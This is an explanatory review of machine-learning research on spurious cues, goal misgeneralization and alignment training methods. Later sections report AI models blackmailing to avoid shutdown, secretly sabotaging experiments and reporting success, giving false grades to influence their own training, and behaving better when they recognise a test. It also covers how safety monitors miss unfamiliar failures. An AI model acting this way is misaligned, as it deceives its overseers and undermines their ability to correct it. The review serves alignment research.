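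The differences between the models are important because they show that the seed helped determine which fault a model had. If training data and conditions of use simply call for different rules, as in Coloured MNIST, models trained in the same way should have much the same fault. In another experiment, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their seeds. On a test of how closely a model's use of pronouns follows gender stereotypes about occupations, the correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.7.

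Higher held-out accuracy can come with lower accuracy on shifted data. Earlier surveys of many models had generally found that the two rose together, but Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported exceptions in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They started with Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. They retrained the last layer of ten networks with ten seeds each and recorded the results after each of ten rounds of training, which gave 1,000 models. They then added 24,000 models from a method that pushes models to rely on different features.

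Accuracy at familiar and unfamiliar hospitals improved together up to a point, after which models that were more accurate at familiar hospitals were less accurate at unfamiliar ones. When Teney and colleagues kept only the final-round results of the 1,000 ordinary models and plotted all the networks on one graph, the trade-off was no longer visible, which may be why earlier surveys missed it. They found trade-offs in four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds. In such cases, developers who choose the model with the best held-out score will pass over the models that perform best under the shift.

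### When no example contradicts the cue

Upweighting, balancing and last-layer retraining all need some bias-conflicting examples, but the version of Waterbirds in which every background matches the bird has none in its training data. One response is to generate them. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a system that cuts the object out of each training image and uses an image generator to make four copies with new backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) takes a similar approach.

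Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, used synthetic backgrounds at an earlier stage. They pasted each cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the network's internal representations of these pictures, which largely cancels out the background's contribution. They then trained the network to give every picture of that object this averaged representation, whatever the background. After this preparation, a simple classifier trained only on Waterbirds images with matching backgrounds scored above 90% in the worst group, which Zaazou and Thomas believe no one had achieved before. Their method came close to its best performance with as few as 50 cut-out objects.

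This does not mean that a network can work out the intended rule from perfectly ambiguous data, because Zaazou and Thomas knew that the background was the spurious cue and deliberately varied it during preparation. For the Waterbirds test, they also took their birds and backgrounds from the photograph collections that Sagawa and colleagues had used. The network still received bias-conflicting information, but before the labelled examples instead of among them.

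*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder case in which nobody has named the cue. Its method, ACE, starts with labelled examples that fit two rules equally well, plus new, unlabelled inputs on which the rules sometimes disagree. For Waterbirds, the new inputs would be pictures that include some birds on the wrong background.

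ACE trains two or more classifiers at once, all of which must classify every labelled example correctly. It then finds the unlabelled inputs on which the classifiers disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there. Small accidental differences grow until, ideally, one classifier relies on the bird and the other on the background. A person can then label a few of the pictures on which the classifiers disagree to identify the intended one.

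ACE needs an estimate of how often the rules disagree on the new inputs, or at least a minimum. Daniels and colleagues tested it on six datasets in which the cue always matched the label. With the minimum set to 10%, ACE beat two earlier methods when the rules disagreed on 10% of inputs. With the minimum set to 50%, it was best when the rules disagreed on at least half of inputs, but did poorly when they disagreed less often. The earlier methods were also sensitive to how often the rules disagreed, because one works best when the two rules are unrelated on the new inputs and the other when they always conflict.

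Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on the standard Waterbirds data, where 5% of the images are bias-conflicting. With the 50% minimum, its bird classifier had an average accuracy of 92.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%, compared with 84.7% and 51.1% for ordinary training. The other classifier identified the background correctly 90.7% of the time, though it was trained without background labels. The researchers used the test labels to decide which classifier was which, so these figures assume a correct choice. They warn that classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant, in which case none of them may follow the intended rule.

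They think the method could help supervise AI systems. Suppose sensors accurately report whether a task went well in all the trusted training data, but an AI agent might later tamper with the sensors. "The task went well" and "the sensors report that it did" then fit the training data equally well. The best method for detecting tampering beat ACE on both tests of this kind, though by no more than a percentage point on one.

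### Agents that run past the coin

The examples so far involve a single answer to a single input. An agent takes many actions in a row, so it can fail in a new setting either by losing its skill or by using that skill to pursue the wrong goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the second kind of failure in agents that learn from reward. In one game, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, in which Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

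Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The coin still had some effect on the agents, which missed it somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one.

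Langosco and colleagues also define formally what it means for an agent to pursue a goal. They compare how well two kinds of explanation predict the agent's path. One treats it as trying to reach some goal, and the other as a device that reacts by fixed rules to what is in front of it. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward but the goal explanation predicts its path better. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading reliably to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

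Goal misgeneralization became much less common when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and a larger share helped further. But 2% won't be enough for every task, since ordinary training on Waterbirds still does badly in the worst group even though 5% of the training images are bias-conflicting. The absolute number of such examples may matter more than the share, since 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 and Waterbirds has only 240 bias-conflicting images, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

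### The wrong kind of variety

CoinRun's designers built its level generator to provide variety, so that agents would learn general skills instead of memorising a route, and the trained agents could handle levels they had never seen. But the position of the coin did not vary, so an agent that learned "go right" would do as well on all 100,000 levels as one that learned "get the coin". Langosco and colleagues suggest that varied levels may even be a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because an agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves will fail when something changes, while one with robust skills can pursue the wrong goal effectively.

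Some variety in the goal's position may not be enough either. In another experiment, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner in the test, even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, which they made larger and larger. The agents improved, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. While the region is small, a mouse that heads for the corner still ends up close to the cheese, so these mazes provide only weak evidence against the rule of going to the corner.

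A third game rewarded agents for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key could use them all. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless. The test changed only the ratio of keys to chests and kept the same objects and rules.

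Two parts of the CoinRun agents, the actor and the critic, seemed to learn different wrong goals from the same training data. The actor chooses moves. The critic estimates how much reward lies ahead and is used only to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall, the critic still gave its highest estimate just in front of the wall, but the actor went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor's behaviour fitted the goal "go right", while the critic's estimates fitted "get to the wall".

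### Colour, shape and chance

The coin and cheese experiments tested whether an agent had learned to pursue an object or a location. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). It seemed to have learned to follow colour rather than shape.

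A later experiment with more than 1,000 agents, in a simplified version of the same maze, suggested a different explanation. The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid alone. If it relies on the green grid, it can detect a yellow gem but can hardly detect a red line. The apparent general preference for colour over shape could therefore come from which grid an agent happened to rely on.

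The researchers tested this by changing the colour of the line. Most of 100 agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many of the same agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem. Some of the remaining asymmetry came from the textures behind the maze, which were unevenly spread over the three grids. When new agents trained against black backgrounds, the difference between red and green lines disappeared.

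Agents trained identically except for the random seed also behaved differently. Given a green line and a yellow gem, one agent would competently reach the line and another the gem. The researchers then trained 512 agents to find a white line on a black background and tested them in 11 situations. Only one of the 512 preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. A developer who trained and tested only ten agents would probably have missed this behaviour.

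Future agents would learn which to choose if a few levels with red lines and yellow gems were added to their training. If such levels are present but rare, methods that select training levels adaptively can help, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proof about mice and cheese suggests. However, no selection method could have found a misplaced coin among the original CoinRun levels, because the program that generated them could not produce one.

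### From planted cues to natural ones

Researchers who plant a cue know what it is and can sort the data by it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out that the standard benchmarks, and most methods for dealing with spurious cues, assume this knowledge. But natural datasets contain many cues that nobody planned. Kirichenko and colleagues mention that in ImageNet, most pictures of butterflies also contain flowers, and most pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding it.

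Balancing the groups quickly becomes impossible as the number of cues grows. Waterbirds has four groups because it has two labels and one yes-or-no cue. Twelve independent cues of this kind would give 2¹³ = 8,192 groups, more than the number of training images, so many groups would be empty. Sagawa and colleagues found signs that group DRO can still help when the groups are imperfectly specified, but someone must have a rough idea of which cues to look for.

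Natural cues can also be harder to remove than planted ones. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, so they may label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. On images where shape and texture conflict, one such network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this rate to 34.0% by retraining the network's last layer on images with scrambled textures. A network trained on such images from the start followed the shape 81.4% of the time. This suggests that the preference for texture also involves earlier layers, whereas reliance on the planted background in Waterbirds was mostly a problem of the last layer.

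Very large datasets do not necessarily remove such cues. Zaazou and Thomas tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models that learned from large collections of captioned images, on Waterbirds without first training them on its training set. Their worst-group accuracies were only 51.3% and 50.9%. Some of the models' mistakes may have had other causes, but Zaazou and Thomas found that both models represent the background strongly alongside the object. Real photographs usually show ducks on water, so a model can pick up this cue without anyone planting it.

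## Experiments on teaching language models good behaviour by demonstration

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open language model, on the same statements of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The two models ended up with different values. One favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

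The difference came from each model's earlier training. OpenAI calls its counterpart to Anthropic's constitution a Model Spec. Li and colleagues wrote two such specs, which gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese. One explained it by a preference for things that are cheap and easy to get, and the other by valuing American culture. They trained each model on artificial documents discussing one of the specs, and then on the cheese data. They call the first stage midtraining because it falls between pretraining and fine-tuning.

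The cheese data are underspecified in the same way as the toy demonstrations in which every harmful request contained a weapon word. "Prefer affordable things", "prefer American things" and "prefer these particular cheeses" all fit every example. The documents changed which of these rules the models learned, without ruling any of them out. The demonstrations still mattered, because models trained only on the documents showed the intended values less strongly.

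### Agents that learn they will be replaced

Li and colleagues then applied the method to a safety problem. In the agentic misalignment tests, which Anthropic published in 2025, a model works as a company's email agent and reads messages showing that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee.

The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each demonstration consisted of one question and one answer. The test is very different because it involves long documents and tools, and the model has to notice the opportunity for itself. The table gives average misalignment rates.

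| Model | Before this training | Demonstrations with written reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column shows a baseline modelled on deliberative alignment, which trains a model on reasoning about its spec as well as on the final answers. The documents made a very large difference on Qwen2.5-32B, but on Qwen3-32B the baseline had already removed most of the misbehaviour.

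Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models that had first read 41 million tokens of documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. With enough data, however, demonstrations with written reasoning caught up with this method on Qwen3-32B, and both came close to zero, a nearly perfect score. In that case the documents mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed, but the test can't show whether one method is still better when both score so well.

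### Rules, subrules and reasons

A company that writes a spec can explain its rules or add more. A model that has learned the reason for a rule may be able to apply the rule in a case nobody foresaw, but reasons can be too vague to settle a hard case that an explicit subrule would cover.

Li and colleagues compared three specs based on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second also explained the values behind them. The third divided the rules into many subrules and was about as long as the second. They used the same amount of training data for each spec.

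Adding either subrules or explanations to the spec lowered the average misalignment rate. Explanations were better than subrules at preventing a model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful action. The Qwen2.5 model did this 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3 the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. This is some evidence for explaining rules, but it comes from five rules and one family of tests.

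### How easily examples override the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined the method in an invented world where an AI dispatcher chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers that maximise profit, and others on documents about dispatchers that follow a seven-clause charter. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

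When the two motives conflicted in the test, the model trained on text about the charter followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on text about profit took the profitable option 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result in a much larger model.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model took the profitable option only 46% of the time. The conflicting examples, which totalled fewer than 100,000 tokens, had more influence than 190 million tokens of documents.

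We would expect a change in this direction if training eliminates rules that contradict the examples, because "follow the charter" gives the wrong answer to the 164 new examples, while "maximise profit" fits all 8,192. Agents in the CoinRun game also improved greatly when the coin was moved from its usual place in 2% of their training levels. A few well-chosen demonstrations can therefore correct a wrong lesson, but they can also override nearly everything that the documents taught if they contain a consistent mistake.

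After fine-tuning with the conflicting examples, the charter model mostly stopped following the charter but still discussed and endorsed it about as often as before, so talking to the model did not reveal the change.

In another experiment, all the demonstrations followed the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. The models learned those five fully, with or without the documents. The other two clauses appeared only in the documents, which raised compliance with them from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion weights. Some of this gain came from documents that included examples of dispatchers applying the two clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced these with general descriptions, the gain shrank.

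The documents' effect also depended on the training method. In another model, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when fine-tuning used demonstrations, but by only 8 when it used reward and the model answered without reasoning first. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the profitable option.

The experiments used simple tasks and a short fine-tuning stage, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may do midtraining differently. But their results cast doubt on whether documents can make up for missing or wrong demonstrations.

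Later training can also remove the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on a few thousand documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The comparison was uneven, because the first model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million.

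### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In agentic misalignment tests published by Anthropic, models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause. The safety training data or the data for teaching skills might have accidentally encouraged such behaviour, or the safety data might have had a gap.

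They concluded that a gap in the training data was largely responsible. Almost all the data for making Claude helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tools. That had been enough when people mainly used the models for chatting, but the test gives the model an email account and a job to do. The training examples were correct, but none of them covered that situation.

Kutasov and colleagues think that when the model has no relevant examples, it falls back on its pretraining, treating the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acting as an AI would in science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Misbehaviour also declined during later training with reward, which would be surprising if that training had caused it.

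### Good decisions and good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct a model's misbehaviour by demonstrating the right behaviour in similar scenarios. They generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. The average misalignment rate on tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

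They then kept the same kind of scenario but improved the responses. They generated these with extra instructions to the model, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The AI in the new transcripts made the same decision as before, but was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
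|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios close to the test, good decisions | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios close to the test, good decisions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because that dataset worked as well as one 28 times larger that closely resembled the test, even though the AI in its conversations faces no dilemma of its own and has nothing to gain. Instead, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the AI what to do. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, wonders whether to let automated defences act without human approval in more cases.

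The quality of the responses accounted for most of the effect. In the final step of producing the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. A similar step improved the users' questions, but leaving it out raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

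Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations work better when they include the reasons for an action. The evidence fits this, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. Rewriting a response can change its tone, caution and quality of advice as well as its explanation, and any of these could have contributed to the improvement.

Training on scenarios similar to the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve held-out measures, in which an automated auditor examines the model in many other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of the automated audit.

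Training a model on scenarios like those in a test makes a good score weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, together with fictional stories in which AIs behave well. Training on a large collection of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Models learned the content of the constitution better from the documents than from the same material rewritten as chat, possibly because they acquire most of their knowledge from ordinary text.

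The benefit persisted through training with reward, unlike the effect in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, which faded. This may be because Anthropic used far more text. Its later training also aimed at harmlessness, and so encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh's later training was unrelated to animals.

One experiment tested variety more directly. In the original training with reward, most exercises consisted of a harmful request with a short system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) or none at all. Kutasov and colleagues left the requests unchanged but added descriptions of tools and made the system prompts longer and more varied. The tools were never needed, and a person was always present in the conversation, but models still improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests when their training included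 the modified exercises.

Varying the setting in which requests appeared, while keeping the requests the same, produced a small but noticeable gain. Developers with a fixed budget can't tell from this result how to choose between more kinds of request and more examples of each.

### What the tests leave out

Anthropic developed these methods, applied them to its own models and largely designed the tests. It has used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. Kutasov and colleagues say this score does not guarantee safety in other situations, since the tests cover a finite set. They mostly experimented on small and medium-sized models, and they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

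A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of failure in simulated workplaces, using models from six companies. They found four:

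- A coding agent that objected to an experiment secretly sabotaged it and reported success.
- An office assistant helped a company founder mislead investors and alter records.
- Models that were grading other models gave false grades to influence future training.
- An assistant that could not contact outsiders itself helped a hesitant employee leak confidential information.

Covert sabotage occurred in 11 of 20 runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of 20 with Kimi K2.6, but in none of the 200 runs with the other ten models. Helping to alter records was much more widespread. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted some of them to particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank the models or to estimate how often such behaviour occurs in real use.

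The false grades are especially relevant to teaching ethics by demonstration. Claude models judged whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused on ethical grounds, for example because the work supported mass surveillance, so the correct grade was "non-compliant". When told that this grade would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "compliant" 74.4% of the time. When "compliant" was the grade that would discourage refusals, it gave that false answer only 3.3% of the time.

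The reasoning that came with many of these answers showed concern for good conduct, which Anthropic's training aims to instil. But the model acted on that concern by deceiving the people it worked for, when it could have declined to give a grade. The experiment did not compare models with different training, so it can't show whether training in ethics makes such deception more likely.

### Cues under different training methods

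Responses can also contain spurious cues, such as length, flattery or a favourite word. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the choice of training method matters by planting cues in either 10% or 90% of the training data.

The experiments compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two responses to the same prompt. KTO trains it on responses marked as good or bad. The table gives accuracy averaged over three Llama models, with 10% and 90% of the data affected.

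| Task and planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: correct solutions contain a certain word | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Arithmetic: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Questions about a text: correct responses contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions about a text: correct response is always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

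DPO and KTO did better at arithmetic, and supervised fine-tuning usually did better on questions about a text. However, these gaps appeared even when only 10% of the data was affected. Shuieh and colleagues did not train on clean data for comparison, so much of the difference may be unrelated to the cues.

Between 10% and 90%, planting a word or a date made almost no difference, probably because a model can include a date and still answer correctly. A model that responds "No answer" cannot also give the right answer, and here performance fell most with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce its examples. A superficial pattern in the training data is therefore most harmful when following it prevents the model from doing the task.

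### Training on ties

Preference data can teach a spurious cue even when every label is correct. Suppose better responses also tend to be longer. DPO in effect gives each response a score, and the loss for a pair is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the preferred response's score minus the other's. In a simple model of the process,

m = (weight on quality × difference in quality) + (weight on length × difference in length).

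If the preferred response is usually longer, increasing the weight on length makes m larger and reduces the loss. The model then learns to favour length for its own sake. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that unlimited data from the same source would not prevent this, because the new pairs would have the same pattern.

Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in other ways, such as length. Each response in a tie is equally likely to carry the "preferred" label. The difference in quality is zero, so m depends only on length, and the average loss is

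½ log(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ log(1 + e^m).

This average loss is lowest, at 0.69, when m = 0. If the model scores the longer response 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 when the longer response is labelled "preferred" and 2.13 when the shorter one is, an average of 1.13. The loss rises more when the label goes against length than it falls when the label agrees. Training on ties therefore pushes the weight on length towards zero without directly changing the weight on quality.

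In earlier experiments by the same group, a small language model learned to recommend hotels from data in which irrelevant details, such as the street number, nearly always predicted the better hotel. When the test reversed this pattern, the model was right 64% of the time. Adding pairs of equally good hotels that differed strongly in the irrelevant details, equal in number to 30% of the data, raised accuracy on the reversed test to 87%. Accuracy on familiar data stayed at 92%. In a simpler neural network, accuracy on reversed data stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000.

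A model learns nothing from a tie between two responses it already scores equally. Moya and colleagues therefore prefer ties where the current model's two scores are furthest apart, which they can find by running the model without further training. In their tests, this reduced reliance on spurious cues about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties.

To make these ties, they take a preferred response and change a spurious feature that someone has already identified, while trying to preserve the response's quality. A varied collection of ties could in principle also reduce the model's reliance on spurious features that nobody has noticed, as long as the tied responses happen to differ in those features and someone can judge that the responses are equally good. The theory also assumes that training only changes the weights on fixed features, which is a simplification for a large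 language model.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a variation for teaching a model new facts. The variation always labels ties against the style of the preferred responses, and weights them to cancel the average difference in style across the data.

Developers can also avoid creating some cues by using more varied sources. If one model generates all the preferred responses and another generates all the rejected ones, DPO can succeed by learning to tell the two models apart. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares this setup with a varied pool of models, keeping the prompts and the difference in quality the same. Training accuracy at distinguishing preferred from rejected responses differed by about 27% between the two setups, which suggests that the single-pair data contained signals unrelated to quality.

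### When more varied safety data help

Varied training examples don't guarantee that what a model learns will carry over to new subjects. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a very small language model to reproduce the spread of opinions in public surveys. The model did well on new questions from the same surveys, but what it learned about one topic carried over to another only to the extent that the two were related, as politics and trust in institutions are. A model trained in a similar way on answers from a game show lost some of its ability to write creatively.

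*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested variety in safety data more systematically. The researchers trained classifiers to read a conversation and judge whether an AI had behaved safely, but left seven kinds of failure out of the training data. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations. A classifier based on the open model Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of familiar kinds, but on average only 31.3% of those of the excluded kinds.

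Feng and colleagues then added six of the excluded kinds to the training data and tested the classifier on the seventh. An improvement could mean only that one of the six resembled the seventh. To allow for this, they also trained six separate classifiers, adding only one of the six kinds to the training data for each, and counted the unsafe conversations that at least one of these classifiers caught. If variety has a benefit of its own, the single classifier trained on all six kinds should catch more. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations caught.

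| Failure in the test | Original data only | At least one of six separate classifiers | One classifier trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Advice meant to control the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
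| Jailbreaks (tricks to evade safety rules) | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |

The extra data helped with every kind of failure, but training on all of it together gave a clear additional benefit only for scheming and hidden tool use. For scheming, the benefit appeared in all six language models Feng and colleagues tried. For hidden tool use, it appeared in all three sizes of Gemma 2, while the two larger Qwen2.5 models did slightly worse. The classifiers could still barely detect insecure code.

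The comparison favours the group of six classifiers, because if each wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations, together they could wrongly flag up to 6%. A stricter threshold for the group would have made the single classifier look better. Still, Feng and colleagues have good reason to warn against relying on variety alone.

Feng and colleagues' result is compatible with the small gain Anthropic got from adding unused tools to its training data. Judging conversations is a different task from behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers had also worked out that their data lacked tools before adding them, whereas Feng and colleagues measured what happens when the next failure is of a kind nobody anticipated.

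For such cases they suggest adding a detector that flags any conversation unlike the training data, whether or not it looks harmful. Adding their best version to the classifier raised the average detection rate for the seven excluded kinds from 31.3% to 39.2%. Such detectors can also raise many false alarms. One flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili because its training data had contained none. The rate fell to 7.6% after Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to that data.

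## Experiments with mislabelled, low-quality and machine-generated data

A few examples of a kind missing from the training data can help a great deal, as Feng and colleagues' Swahili conversations did. More examples of kinds already in the data usually help too, but each helps less than the last, and experimenters have measured how quickly the benefit shrinks.

### Learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same datasets, roughly doubling the amount each time. They did this for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. With very little data, the networks did hardly better than guessing. After that, the error followed a power law,

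error ≈ floor + a × m^(−β),

where m is the number of examples and a is a constant. The floor is the error that remains however much data the network gets, for instance because the input doesn't determine the answer. The rest is the reducible error, and halving it takes 2^(1/β) times as much data.

The guarantees in learning theory require a number of examples that grows with 1/ε or 1/ε², which corresponds to a β of 1 or 0.5. Hestness and colleagues measured values of β between 0.07 and 0.35.

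| β | Data needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|
| 1 (theory, if some rule is perfect) | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 (theory, if none has to be) | 4 times |
| 0.35 (fastest measured) | 7.2 times |
| 0.128 (translation) | 225 times |
| 0.07 (slowest measured) | 20,000 times |

The translation networks were trained on 4.5 million sentences, so halving their reducible error would take about a billion. Better network designs reduced error at every dataset size but did not make it fall faster as data was added.

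Progress may be this slow because real data contain a few common situations and many rare ones. A learner that only memorises would make mistakes only on kinds of input it has not yet seen. If the kth most common kind occurs in proportion to 1/k^1.5, then β is 1/3, and halving the error takes 8 times as much data. If the frequencies fall more slowly, as 1/k^1.1, rare kinds make up much more of the total, and halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses a toy model that can produce a power law with any exponent. If this explanation is right, collecting more data at random fills gaps slowly, because most new examples repeat what the learner already knows.

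The best-known formula for language models is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a sum of three losses: a floor that remains because nobody can fully predict the next word, a loss from having too small a model, and a loss from having too little data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted exponent for data as 0.2849, so halving the data loss takes 11.4 times as many tokens. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, that increase would reduce the total loss only from 1.92 to 1.85 nats, because the floor alone is 1.69. These figures are approximate, since *Chinchilla Scaling* attempted to replicate the fit and got different values.

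A learning curve also assumes that the training method stays the same. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. They plot the loss against release dates, so the plot can't show how much of the improvement came from more data, larger models or better methods.

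### Reading the same text again

The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new, but developers are running short of good text and often train on it for several passes, called epochs. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), a 2023 study found that training for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as using new text, that further epochs still helped noticeably up to about 16, and that the gains ended at 40.

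In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition by finding how much new text would have given the same loss. They trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens. After four epochs, a model with 59 million weights had learned as much from the 3 billion repeated tokens as it would have from 2.4 billion new ones. For a model with a billion weights, the repeated tokens were equivalent to only 1.8 billion new ones. In their main experiments, tokens in the second epoch were worth 87–102% as much as new ones. The average value of a repeated token fell to half after four or five epochs for models with up to 20 training tokens per weight, and after about ten for models with 300.

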